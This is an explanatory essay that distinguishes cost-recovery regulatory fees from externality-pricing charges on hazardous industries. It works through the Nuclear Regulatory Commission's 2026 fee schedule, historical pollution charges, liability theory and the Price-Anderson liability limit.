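# Cost-recovery licensing fees and externality-pricing charges, from hazardous industries to frontier AI

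## The two kinds of charge and how to tell them apart

Firms that run hazardous operations, such as nuclear reactors or oil tankers, often owe the government payments that other firms do not. Governments charge them for two reasons. The first is to fund regulation, since legislators may prefer that the industry pay for it rather than taxpayers. The second is that a hazardous operation can hurt people who have no stake in it, and a firm that never pays for that harm has too little reason to prevent it. Legislators have begun to include fees in laws and bills on frontier AI, the most computationally demanding AI models, and these fees could also serve either purpose.

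A cost-recovery fee funds the regulator. The regulator's spending sets the total, and some rule divides that total among the firms it oversees. Firms often pay in two parts. A service fee covers specific work for one applicant or licensee, such as reviewing an application, usually at an hourly rate. An annual fee spreads the regulator's remaining costs over a class of licensees. Both fees rest on what economists call the benefit principle, which holds that whoever enjoys a publicly provided benefit should pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* illustrates the principle with passports, whose cost should fall more on people who travel abroad than on people who stay at home. US budget policy likewise treats a licence to run a business as a special benefit to its holder.

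An externality-pricing charge equals the cost that an activity imposes on people who are neither its owners nor its customers and who receive no payment for it, such as residents of a fishing town down the coast from an oil terminal. Economists call this cost an externality and the charge a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist A. C. Pigou. Officials can try to measure the damage from chimney smoke because it happens every day. Accidents don't happen in most years, so a charge for them has to equal the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) points out that the expected harm from a tanker depends both on the strength of its hull and on how much fishing and tourism a spill would ruin.

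### Two formulas

The arithmetic of cost recovery takes two steps:

Total fees = regulator's budget − excluded items

Fee for one firm = total fees × that firm's share under the allocation rule

The excluded items are work that legislators have chosen to fund from taxes. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) subtracts $152.6 million of exclusions from a budget of $971.5 million, leaving about $819 million for applicants and licensees to pay. The allocation rule can divide the total equally among firms, or weight each firm's share by its size or by the hours that staff spend on it.

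The externality price needs one line:

Charge for one firm = (probability of an accident × damage to others) − what the firm already expects to pay in liability

The subtraction is there because courts already make firms pay for some of the harm they do. A firm that expects to compensate every victim in full would pay twice if it also faced a full charge. In Shavell's model, *y* is the expected harm from each unit of activity, such as a shipment of oil, and *p* is the chance that someone sues when harm occurs. The best charge alongside liability is (1 − *p*) × *y*, the part of expected harm that liability leaves uncorrected. This is zero if victims always sue and the full *y* if they never do. The model leaves out firms too poor to pay a judgment, but Shavell notes that their inability to pay also pushes expected liability below expected harm. For an accident whose damages would be several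 times what the firm could pay, this probably matters more than victims' failure to sue.

The two formulas have no term in common. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-25 Revised* (2017), which sets the federal rule on "full cost", lists salaries, pensions, rent, supervision, enforcement, research and the writing of standards, all of which are costs to the government. It does not list damage to a plant's neighbours.

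### Three plants and one regulator

An invented case makes the difference easier to see. Three identical plants share a regulator that spends $30 million a year. There are no exclusions and the plants split the bill equally, so each pays $10 million. Each plant also has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage to other people. Its expected harm is therefore $20 million a year, and so is its externality price, provided that liability would make it pay nothing. (If each plant had $5 billion with which to compensate victims, and courts made it pay that much, its expected liability would be $5 million and the charge would fall to $15 million. The figures below leave liability out.)

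The gap between $10 million and $20 million means little in itself. If each plant had a 1-in-2,000 chance of the same accident, both methods would produce a $10 million bill, and the amount would not show which kind of charge it was. The two charges differ in how they respond when conditions change.

| Change from the starting point | Cost-recovery fee | Externality-pricing charge |
|---|---|---|
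| None | $10m each; $30m in all | $20m each; $60m in all |
| One plant halves its accident risk | $10m each; $30m in all | $10m for the safer plant, $20m for each of the others; $50m in all |
| The regulator becomes 10% cheaper | $9m each; $27m in all | $20m each; $60m in all |
| One plant closes | $15m for each of the two left; $30m in all | $20m for each of the two left; $40m in all |

Under the externality price, the plant that halves its risk saves $10 million a year, which equals the reduction in expected harm to other people, so any safety measure costing less than that saves the plant money. Cost recovery gives it no such reward and may even charge it more. Suppose the regulator's staff spend 2,000 hours reviewing the new safety equipment and bill the plant $300 an hour, with no change to the overall budget. The plant owes a service fee of $600,000, and all three plants split the remaining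 $29.4 million equally. The safer plant therefore owes $10.4 million in total, while the other two owe $9.8 million each.

If the regulator does the same work for 10% less, every fee falls by $1 million. The externality price doesn't change, because the plants are as dangerous as before. If the regulator instead saved the money by cutting inspections, and accidents became 10% more likely as a result, the externality price would rise to $22 million while the fee still fell to $9 million.

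When one of the three plants closes, cost-recovery fees rise for the other two. They must now cover the regulator's whole $30 million budget, so each plant's fee rises from $10 million to $15 million, although neither has done anything differently. A real regulator would probably have less work after the closure, but even if its budget fell to $24 million, each remaining plant would pay $12 million. Under an externality price, the remaining plants' charges stay the same. The government collects $20 million less, but nobody has to make up the difference because the closed plant's hazard is gone too.

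### Four questions to ask of a charge

The example yields four questions that apply to any charge, whatever the industry.

- What sets the total? If the answer is a budget, the charge recovers costs. If the total rises and falls with the harm or risk that firms create, the charge prices an externality.
- What is the charge base, the quantity on which officials calculate the bill? Staff hours and the number of reactors track a regulator's workload. Tonnes emitted track harm. Revenue tracks neither very closely, though it does show who can afford to pay.
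- Does a firm's bill fall when the firm becomes safer?
- What is the money for? A cost-recovery fee fails if it does not cover the regulator's costs. An externality price has already done its main work once firms face it, and the government may spend the proceeds on anything.

The questions need to be asked together, because each can mislead alone. If the three plants divided the $30 million in proportion to accident risk instead of equally, a plant that alone halved its risk would pay $6 million and the other two would pay $12 million each. The charge is based on risk, and the plant's bill falls when it becomes safer. But if all three plants halved their risk, each would pay $10 million again, because the budget still sets the total and any plant's saving is added to the others' bills.

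Conversely, a government might estimate that plants cause an average of $20 million in expected harm and charge each plant that sum, without measuring its individual risk. This is an externality-pricing charge because harm sets the total, but it is an imprecise one. In Shavell's model, the state can observe how much oil a firm ships but not how carefully. A tax on shipments therefore gives the firm a reason to consider how much oil it ships, but no reason to train the crew or install sonar.

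The account that receives a charge is weak evidence of which kind of charge it is. The Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to pay user charges into the general fund of the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise. A fee that exactly matches a regulator's costs can therefore go into the same fund as income tax, while the regulator gets its budget separately from Congress.

### What the label leaves open

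Official usage does not consistently call cost-recovery charges "fees" and externality prices "taxes". The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, found no standard definition of a regulatory user fee, so its *Federal User Fees* (2015) defines one as a fee that regulated entities pay in conjunction with regulatory activities. It also warns that fees fall along a spectrum. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes fees from taxes by the payer's freedom to choose, though it grants that anyone who declines to pay may be unable to carry on many activities legally. But the White House's *Analytical Perspectives* (2023), a volume of the federal budget, places regulatory and licensing fees much closer to taxes, because firms have to pay them. Courts apply their own tests.

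A charge called a "tax" may also pay for a government service rather than put a price on harm. The Office of Management and Budget accepts an excise tax as another way to charge people for a government service, and gives the gasoline tax that pays for highways as its example. Some charges fit neither kind, because they raise revenue beyond the regulator's costs and aren't based on harm. *The Growth of Federal User Charges* (Richardson, 1995), a memorandum for the Congressional Budget Office, describes one such charge, the registration fee of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Companies paid a small percentage of the value of the securities they were offering. The Commission's fees came to $593 million in 1994, 229% of what the agency spent, and most of the proceeds went into general funds.

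Richardson also lists taxes that paid into funds for cleaning up hazards or compensating victims. These look more like prices on harm, but whether oil companies paid the oil spill tax depended on the fund's balance rather than the risk their cargoes posed. The government suspended the tax in July 1993, when the fund passed its $1 billion limit.

*Economic Disincentives for Pollution Control* (Irwin and Liroff, 1974), an Environmental Law Institute study for the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines an economic disincentive as a government charge whose principal purpose is to discourage conduct that is legal but imposes social costs. The label legislators use, whether charge, tax or fee, doesn't affect the classification. The study puts licence fees and user charges in a different class. A user charge compensates the public for a service or facility, such as a sewage works. A licence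 fee funds the programme that regulates the licensed activity, and must generally bear a reasonable relation to what the programme costs. Taxes mainly raise revenue, and fines punish people who have broken the law.

Their category includes more than externality prices. If the legislature meant to discourage the three plants, a charge of $1 million or $200 million on each would be a disincentive, but only a charge of $20 million would equal the expected harm. Purpose is also hard to determine when a statute lists several, and Irwin and Liroff concede that some licence fees reflect social costs as well as administrative ones. These are reasons to consider how the amount charged changes as well as what the sponsors intended.

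Vermont's "pollution charges", one of Irwin and Liroff's cases, show that a charge's name may not match how it works. The state enacted them in 1970 for firms and towns that needed time to build treatment works. The law called for a price per unit of waste and told a state board to approximate in economic terms the damage to other users of the water, so on paper the charge was an externality price. Two years later the legislature amended the law to defer and eventually excuse the charges for anyone who complied with a pollution permit. Only violators would ever pay, which in Irwin and Liroff's view made the charge a fine, though its name had not changed. By December 1973 the state had collected nothing.

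Irwin and Liroff also discuss the "contingency fees" that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, proposed in 1972. Reactor owners would have paid these only after a major accident had cost the government money. Irwin and Liroff still did not count them as a disincentive, because the fees spread the cost of one plant's accident across the whole industry and so gave no single plant much reason to be more careful.

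Michigan's "surveillance fees" were closer to cost recovery than they looked. After inspectors found mercury in factory effluent in 1970, the state began to charge dischargers according to the volume and strength of their waste, which commentators took for a pollution charge. But the statute barred the state from collecting more in a year than it had appropriated for monitoring, and capped the fee at $9,000 for any factory that met the discharge limits. About 1,000 firms filed reports and paid roughly $1 million a year in total. Monitoring expanded a good deal, but discharges of the most toxic materials did not change.

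A parallel fee on air pollution charged $100 a ton for substances such as asbestos and mercury, $20 for particulates and $10 for sulphur dioxide. Although these rates look as if they were based on harm, officials multiplied the result by a correction factor, never above 1.0, which they reset every year to keep total fees within the monitoring budget.

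## The view that licensees should pay what the regulator costs

Michigan's correction factor kept air pollution fees within the state's monitoring budget, however much harm the pollution did. People who favour cost recovery think this limit is right because a licensee owes the government only the cost of the regulation it makes necessary.

Supporters of this view argue that licensees create the need for regulation and benefit from holding a licence. Without reactors, the government would need no reactor inspectors. Inspections also protect a plant's neighbours, but the neighbours need protecting only because the plant is there. The plant's owner already pays its own safety engineers and recovers their salaries through the price of electricity. Government inspectors are arguably another cost of making electricity safely. If so, the people who buy the electricity should bear that cost, rather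 than taxpayers who may get their power from somewhere else.

The law professor Clayton Gillette and the economist Thomas Hopkins set out the economic case in *Federal User Fees* (1987), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. They treat a fee as a price. Companies have little reason to limit the staff hours they use when licence reviews are free, but an hourly charge gives them a reason to submit complete applications and request only reviews that are worth the cost. The recommendation that followed the study, ACUS's *User Fees* (1987), describes whether to charge for a given service as a policy decision, and notes that a presidential survey on cost control had urged the government to charge more widely.

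The price argument is much stronger for service fees than for annual fees, because a reactor owner can't lower its annual fee by asking for less regulation. Annual fees make up 77% of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to collect for fiscal 2026, so the case for most of that money has to depend on fairness and the saving to taxpayers.

Supporters also expect fees to help a regulator's funding keep up with its work. If ten companies apply for licences instead of five, income from service fees roughly doubles, and legislators don't have to find the money elsewhere. The link is looser for the Commission, because Congress sets the Commission's budget in an appropriations act and the Commission then recovers that amount from the industry. Fees make it easier for Congress to approve a bigger budget, but they don't increase the budget automatically.

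### How the industry's share grew

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges service fees under the oldest of its fee statutes, the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which encourages federal agencies to recover the cost of services they provide to identifiable recipients. Its annual fees came from efforts to reduce the federal deficit in the 1980s. According to the Commission, a 1985 budget act required it to recover 33% of its budget, and it began charging annual fees in fiscal 1987 to reach that figure. The same act authorised fees for federal pipeline safety work, on the reasoning that pipeline companies benefited from it and taxpayers should not have to fund it.

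Congress raised the Commission's target to at least 45% in 1987. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 raised it to about 100%, excluding certain amounts. Congress lowered the target by two percentage points a year from fiscal 2001 until it reached 90% in fiscal 2005.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 now governs most of the calculation. It requires the Commission to recover about 100% of its budget "to the maximum extent practicable", apart from a list of excluded activities. The Commission must collect service fees first and use annual fees for the remainder. Under the act, annual fees should, as far as practicable, bear a reasonable relation to the cost of providing regulatory services, so what licensees owe is based on the regulator's costs. The act also limits the annual fee for an operating reactor to its fiscal 2015 level, adjusted for inflation.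 That limit is $6.537 million for fiscal 2026, almost $1 million above the actual fee.

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which Congress passed to speed up the deployment of new reactors, moved some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs back to taxpayers. It excluded from fee recovery the agency's work on nuclear exports and international cooperation, and some permit reviews for demonstration reactors on Energy Department and national security sites. It also cut the hourly rate for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors.

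### From the budget to the hourly rate

The fiscal 2026 calculation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs as follows.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Budget | $971.5m |
| Less excluded activities | −$152.6m |
| Less adjustment for invoices paid in a different year | −$0.1m |
| **Total to recover from applicants and licensees** | **$818.8m** |
| of which service fees (estimate) | $188.2m |
| of which annual fees | $630.6m |

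Taxpayers therefore still fund about 16% of the budget. Some of the exclusions from fees follow from the beneficiary-pays argument. For example, many states have agreements with the Commission to license users of radioactive materials themselves. Overseeing and supporting those states costs the Commission $24.9 million, and it is hard to argue that its own licensees cause that work or gain much from it.

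Other exclusions are subsidies. The fee exemption for nonprofit educational institutions costs $13.7 million, and discounts for small firms cost $10.4 million. Another $59.2 million covers international and export work, preparations for regulating advanced reactors, and overhead that advanced reactor applicants no longer pay. Reactor developers are among the main beneficiaries of this spending, so under a strict version of the argument they would pay for it. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the budget grew by $27.4 million and the exclusions by $15.5 million, so taxpayers took on more than half of the increase.

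The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024) points out that full fee funding may discourage agency staff from administering waivers that would benefit society but take resources. The exclusions address this worry at the Commission, because taxes cover the cost of the main waivers, so a university's exemption doesn't add to anyone else's bill.

Service fees depend on an hourly rate. The Commission adds up three kinds of cost and divides the total by the hours that staff spend directly on regulatory work. For fiscal 2026 the costs are:

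- $361.3 million for the salaries and benefits of those staff
- $115.3 million for support within the regulatory programmes
- $312.3 million for agency-wide support, such as rent, information technology and the inspector general

These come to $788.9 million. (The Commission would subtract certain other receipts, including nuclear indemnity fees, but they round to zero.) It expects the equivalent of 1,582.1 full-time staff to work directly on regulation for 1,481 hours each, after leave, training and general administration. That makes 2,343,090 hours:

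$788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 hours = $337 an hour

Only about $154 of the $337 hourly rate pays for the people doing the reviews. The rest is overhead, and the Commission generally bills for contractors separately. For many routine licences it charges a flat fee, which is the hourly rate multiplied by the average number of hours an application takes. One common type of medical licence costs $10,400, or about 31 hours of staff time.

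The hourly rate is 5.9% higher than the $318 charged in fiscal 2025, even though the costs it covers fell by 3.3%. The agency lost the equivalent of about 121 full-time direct staff, mainly through resignations, and the hours available fell by 8.7%. Agency-wide support costs barely changed, so the rate rose largely because the cost of the same buildings and computers was spread over fewer hours. When a commenter questioned the support costs, the Commission replied that it has to maintain its infrastructure whatever the size of its staff. This weakens the idea that fees follow the workload, since much of the cost they cover doesn't fall when the workload does.

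### Why each reactor owes $5.554 million

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the annual fee for reactors by taking the budget it allocates to operating power reactors, subtracting the service fees it expects from that work, and dividing the rest equally among the reactors.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for operating reactors | $668.9m | $682.4m |
| Less expected service fees | −$174.1m | −$158.6m |
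| Shared transport costs, low-level waste surcharge and billing adjustments | $5.3m | $3.8m |
| Total for annual fees (after rounding) | $500.0m | $527.6m |
| Operating reactors | 94 | 95 |
| **Annual fee for each reactor** | **$5.319m** | **$5.554m** |

Each reactor also owes $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel storage and decommissioning, for a combined annual fee of $5.879 million. The fee is the same regardless of the reactor's age, location or safety record.

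The Commission attributes the $235,000 increase in the main fee to a $13.5 million rise in its budget for operating reactors. The budget rose partly to pay for construction connected with an office relocation, the Three White Flint North project. New contracts for security and privacy software added to the increase, as did research on subjects such as steam generators and corrosion. Savings on licensing and inspection offset some of these costs.

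Expected service fees fell by $15.5 million because staff had found ways to review licence renewals in fewer hours, they had finished reviewing NuScale's small reactor design, and a government shutdown had reduced billing. An owner renewing a licence gains from a quicker review. But annual fees have to cover whatever service fees don't, so unless the budget falls by as much as service fees do, every reactor owner pays part of the difference.

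But the return of Palisades, a Michigan plant that had closed and was being decommissioned, lowered the fee for each of the other reactors by about $59,000. Without it, the same $527.6 million would have been split among 94 reactors, at $5.613 million each.

None of these causes is a change in the chance of an accident or in the damage one would do. The research comes closest, since a failing steam generator is a safety problem, but every owner contributes the same amount whether its steam generators are sound or corroded. Palisades, as another working reactor, adds to the country's total accident risk, but under this formula it reduced the other reactors' bills.

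Fees rise when licensees leave. Connecticut took over the licensing of its radioactive materials at the end of fiscal 2025, and the number of materials users under the Commission fell from about 2,300 to 2,200. Annual fees then rose in every category of materials licence, including from $21,600 to $23,300 for that common medical licence. The Commission cites Connecticut's departure as a main reason, along with higher shared costs for regulating the transport of radioactive material.

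### How size and hazard affect the fee

A flat fee of $5.554 million would be hard on a small plant, which has much less electricity to sell than a large one, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate annual fee for small modular reactors. It varies with their licensed thermal power, the rate at which they may produce heat. The fee dates from fiscal 2016 and at first covered only designs cooled by ordinary water. In fiscal 2023 the Commission extended it to other designs and added a separate minimum fee and rate for reactors of up to 250 megawatts of heat. An owner can also combine several small reactors on one site into a "bundled unit" for billing. No small modular reactor licensed by the Commission is operating yet, so nobody owes this fee for fiscal 2026.

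The schedule makes cost recovery easier on small plants by basing fees on reactors' power instead of their number, but it doesn't put a price on risk. Power is a rough guide to how much damage an accident could do, because a larger reactor contains more radioactive material, but not to how likely an accident is. Two small reactors of the same size would owe the same fee even if one were ten times as likely to fail. The Commission's budget would also still determine the total that the industry paid.

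Hazard has a more direct effect on the fees of factories that make nuclear fuel. Each of the two plants handling highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, owes $5.827 million a year. The three that make low-enriched fuel owe $1.975 million each. The Commission scores each type of plant on how much general regulatory effort its safety and security require. Riskier operations score higher, but only because they need more extensive rules and guidance.

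While looking for ways to reduce the burden on small firms, the Commission considered basing their fees on how much radioactivity they possess or how often they use it. Either would have tied fees more closely to hazard. The Commission kept a maximum fee for small firms instead.

### The burden on newcomers

Hourly fees can be hardest on companies that haven't sold anything yet. A reactor developer pays for its review years before the plant earns money, and an unfamiliar design is likely to take more staff time. Some of what the staff learn helps later applicants. The Commission expects an application to need fewer resources if it relies on a technical report that staff have already approved. The first applicant therefore pays for knowledge that its competitors may use, which gives each company a reason to let another go first.

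The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new nuclear energy, has argued since 2021 that applicant fees discourage innovation. Its *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026) adds the broader objection that the public should fund an agency that acts in the public interest. The alliance accepts that this would be difficult. It also wants the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fully funded, federal budgets are tight, and someone else must pay whatever the industry doesn't.

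Congress's answer in the ADVANCE Act was to make advanced reactor applicants pay for reviewers but not for overhead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates the reduced rate from the salaries and benefits of its reactor safety staff alone:

$282.8 million ÷ 1,831,405 hours = $154 an hour

For a review that takes 20,000 staff hours, the developer would owe $6.74 million at the full rate but owes $3.08 million at the reduced rate, before contractors' costs. Taxpayers cover the overhead left out of the reduced rate, which comes to $19.4 million in fiscal 2026, because the act excludes it from fee recovery. One commenter had worried that existing licensees would have to make up the difference. Companies still preparing an application can use the reduced rate until the end of September 2030.

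The price argument for fees arguably favours the lower rate. An extra hour of review uses an hour of staff time but hardly changes the Commission's rent or the cost of its inspector general. A developer paying $154 an hour still has a reason not to waste staff time, and that rate is closer to the cost its request adds. The same reasoning would apply when the owner of an existing plant wants to amend its licence, but the owner still pays $337 an hour.

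### Capping the bill

Even with a lower hourly rate, applicants don't know how many hours they will have to pay for. Annual fees can also be unpredictable when few licensees share them. The fee for the only private uranium recovery site the Commission licenses rose from $27,700 to $50,300 in a year, although the Commission notes that it had been $53,200 the year before it fell to $27,700.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 called on the Commission to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with caps on hourly service fees. The Commission's fiscal 2026 rule set the caps, effective 1 October 2026, but left the deadlines for later.

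Under the rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a cap for each category of application that ends in a final safety evaluation. It estimates the staff hours from past reviews, leaving out unusual cases and allowing for expected efficiency gains. It then multiplies the hours by the hourly rate and adds contract costs. After accepting a complete application, it sets a lower, "tailored" cap where it can, based on the work that application should take.

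The Commission can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a problem that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the Commission didn't cause, and that will lead to substantial delay or a significant increase in resources. A government shutdown, for example, would not qualify.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's press release *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty and Lower Barriers* (2026) presents the fee caps as certainty about the most an applicant could owe, but they provide it for only part of the process. A cap begins when the Commission accepts an application, so it doesn't cover the check before acceptance or the earlier discussions, in which a developer of a new design may need a lot of help. The same published cap can also apply to both microreactors and large reactors. A tailored cap should be more realistic for a small project, but the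 developer learns it only after preparing and submitting the whole application.

A cap also weakens the incentive that hourly billing creates to keep reviews short. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant pays nothing for further hours unless the Commission can show applicant failure. Some commenters predicted that applicants would stall and that staff would avoid work likely to exceed a cap. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expected each side to blame the other for overruns instead of looking for the most efficient way to finish the review. The Commission disagreed. It thinks that caps will make its staff identify important safety issues earlier, and that applicants will want to avoid being at fault. The caps are new, so there is not yet enough evidence to tell who is right.

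The alliance objects that no statute authorises the caps. In its reading, the 1952 act sets a service fee at the hourly rate multiplied by the hours worked. An agency may limit that fee for reasons such as fairness or public policy, but the Commission based its caps on cost data without weighing those reasons. The 2019 act limits annual fees for reactors, not service fees. The ADVANCE Act lowers the hourly rate, offers prizes for reaching licensing milestones and provides for funding both measures, but it does not mention capping a bill. The executive order cannot authorise the caps either, because by its own terms it applies only as far as the law and available appropriations allow.

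The alliance also warns that staff might reject an application rather than risk going over its cap and breaking the Antideficiency Act. That law forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and violations can bring criminal penalties. The alliance asked the Commission to drop the caps, or at least postpone them until the Commission had set deadlines and gained some experience of meeting them.

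The Commission replies that the 2019 act lets it deal with any overrun lawfully, because the act requires it to recover "approximately" 100% of its budget as far as practicable and lets it identify "fee-relief" activities to exclude. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), a report to Congress on the rule, lists the act's fee provisions as the rule's statutory authority. The report checks whether the Commission followed the required procedures and does not rule on the alliance's objection.

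The question of authority matters because somebody has to pay for an overrun. Suppose a review capped at $5 million costs $6 million, through no fault of the applicant. The ordinary formula would add the unpaid $1 million to annual fees, or about $10,500 per operating reactor if that class bore all of it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has promised not to recover overruns from applicants or licensees through service fees or annual fees. It would have to classify the $1 million as fee relief or recover less than its target, and taxpayers would pay in either case.

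This makes the Antideficiency Act problem seem less serious than the alliance suggests. Congress appropriates the Commission's budget first and fees recover it afterwards, so an overrun would probably reduce the Treasury's income rather than leave staff without lawful funding. The alliance has a stronger point about who should decide. Congress specified which overhead taxpayers would cover for advanced reactors, but not that they should pay for reviews that exceed a cap. The Commission thinks overruns are unlikely, and if it is right the sums will be small. If it has set the caps too low, it will move the cost of licensing back to taxpayers without a specific decision by Congress.

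## The view that firms should pay for the risk they impose on others

Reactor owners or taxpayers may cover an overrun on a licence review, but neither pays for the harm an accident would do to the plant's neighbours. Supporters of externality pricing consider this gap more serious than unrecovered review costs. They argue that regulation is only one of the costs a dangerous plant imposes on others, and that an industry that doesn't pay for the rest will build too many plants and run them too carelessly.

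Pigou set out the argument in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the track. The railway counts the cost of coal and drivers but not of the burnt trees, so it runs some trains that are worth less than the damage they do. Pigou proposed that the state tax such activities and subsidise those that bring other people benefits they don't pay for.

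The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), argues from this idea that firms should bear the costs they impose unless someone can make a good case for sparing them. Showing that an industry would disappear without the help isn't enough, because its product may simply be worth less than it costs.

### What the charge has to equal

Fish cope with a little waste much better than with a lot, so each extra tonne released into a river may do more harm than the one before. If the first tonne does $1 of harm, the second $2, and so on, a factory that releases 100 tonnes does about $5,000 of harm, an average of about $50 a tonne. At a charge of $50 a tonne, the factory would remove the hundredth tonne only if that cost less than $50, although removing it would save other people $100. The charge therefore has to equal the marginal harm, meaning the harm done by the last tonne.

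At $100 a tonne, a factory that still releases 100 tonnes pays $10,000, about twice the total harm. The charge is meant to change what the factory does, and the revenue is a by-product, so collecting more than the total harm isn't a mistake. If a cheap new filter let the factory remove all its waste, the charge would raise nothing but would still have achieved its purpose.

The same reasoning applies to accidents, except that the firm can change the size of the harm by taking precautions. Suppose a tanker without an escort tug causes expected harm of $50,000 on each voyage. A tug costs $20,000 and reduces the expected harm to $10,000. The tug is worth hiring because it cuts the combined cost to the firm and others from $50,000 to $30,000. Whether the firm hires it depends on how the state calculates the charge.

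| Charge per voyage | Does the firm hire the tug? | Voyages that go ahead | Expected harm per voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | All profitable ones | $50,000 |
| Equal to the expected harm | Yes | Those worth over $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Flat $50,000 | No | Those worth over $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Flat $10,000 | No | Those worth over $10,000 | $50,000 |

A flat charge, like Shavell's tax on oil shipments, reduces the number of voyages without making any of them safer. The $50,000 charge also stops voyages worth between $30,000 and $50,000, which should go ahead with a tug.

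Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on precautions for each voyage, and *h*(*x*) the expected harm, which falls as *x* rises. The total cost to everyone is *x* + *h*(*x*). If the firm is charged *h*(*x*), its own cost equals this total, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. Under a flat charge *T*, the firm's cost is *x* + *T*, and its cheapest choice is to spend nothing on precautions that only protect other people.

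### Liability, regulation and taxes

A state that can't observe precautions can't set the charge equal to *h*(*x*). Shavell's comparison of liability and taxation therefore favours liability where it works. A court assesses harm after it happens, so nobody in government has to estimate the chance of an accident or check precautions, such as whether a captain is sober. The firm, which usually knows its own operation best, has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damages it would avoid, including those no official could see.

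Liability works badly when victims don't sue or can't prove who harmed them, and when the firm can't pay. Safety regulation avoids both problems because it applies before any accident and binds rich and poor firms alike. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell weighs these advantages against two drawbacks. Regulators often know less than firms about which precautions are worth their cost, and they must spend money supervising firms that would never have caused an accident. Shavell concludes that hazardous activities often need both liability and regulation.

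A corrective tax, like regulation, applies before harm occurs. It also makes the firm consider how much of the activity to carry out, whereas a rule requiring tugs affects that decision only by adding the cost of the tugs. But the tax can reflect only what the state can measure, so Shavell would use it only for harm that liability doesn't cover, where errors in the tax matter less.

The case for adding a charge is strongest when a firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe it caused. One of the hypothetical plants described earlier has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and its owner has $5 billion to pay for it. Equipment that halved the chance of an accident would reduce expected harm by $10 million a year but the owner's expected liability by only $2.5 million, so the owner wouldn't spend $5 million a year on it. Equipment that halved the damage to $10 billion would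 save the owner nothing, because an accident would still bankrupt the owner.

A charge for the uncovered $15 million would correct both decisions, provided that officials recalculated it when the plant became safer. Either improvement would then cut the owner's combined charge and expected liability from $20 million to $10 million. A firm that could never pay $20 billion after an accident may also be able to pay $15 million every year. Compulsory insurance would have the same effect if insurers offered enough cover and based their premiums on safety.

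### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the US nuclear industry must pay for one accident, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit at about $16.3 billion. The reactor owner's private insurance pays first, and the owners of all large reactors then split the cost of any further damage equally, up to the limit.

The owner whose reactor fails therefore contributes at most $165.9 million to the shared part for that reactor, the same as the owner of a sound reactor elsewhere in the country. It would also lose the plant, which is a heavy penalty. But *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, acknowledges that the limit weakens the incentive to prevent the largest releases of radiation. The owner's liability may be the same for a release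 that contaminates a wide area as for a much smaller one.

The act did put a price on part of the risk. It originally promised that the government would pay up to $500 million of damage beyond the owner's private insurance, and it charged owners an "indemnity fee" for that promise. The fee was $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat that a reactor's licence allowed it to produce. *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations still contained that rate in August 2026, for reactors with at least $400 million of federal cover. The rate falls in steps to $6 as the federal cover falls.

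Few reactors still pay by that formula. Private insurance and the shared payments replaced federal cover for large operating reactors, a change the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates to 1982. Their owners now owe a minimum of $100 a year, or $1,000 if they use a certified financial statement to guarantee their shared payments. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that the Commission spends about $45 to collect $100.

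The $30 rate covers reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity, such as university reactors. A university reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat owes $300 a year for $500 million of federal cover. Plants that process plutonium into fuel pay a flat $5,000. The fee could matter more if companies build small commercial reactors. Under the rules that the Congressional Research Service (2018) described for NuScale's small design, a single insurance policy of up to $74 million would have covered 12 reactors. The government would have been liable for damage above that, up to $560 million. A reactor that produces 250 megawatts of heat, or roughly 80 megawatts of electricity, would owe $7,500 a year.

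The indemnity fee is closer to an externality price than anything else these reactors' operators pay the Commission, because it rises with the plant's size and the government's exposure. But Congress set the $30 rate in 1957, and inflation has eroded its value since. Operators also pay the same fee for two reactors of the same size, even if one is far more likely to have an accident or is next to a city.

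### What the liability limit is worth

Several researchers have estimated the subsidy that large reactors receive from the liability limit. They usually define it as the extra premium an owner would pay if it had to insure against all the damage an accident could do to other people. Some defenders of the act have argued that there is no subsidy because no accident has ever reached the limit. Heyes replied in Regulation that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed.

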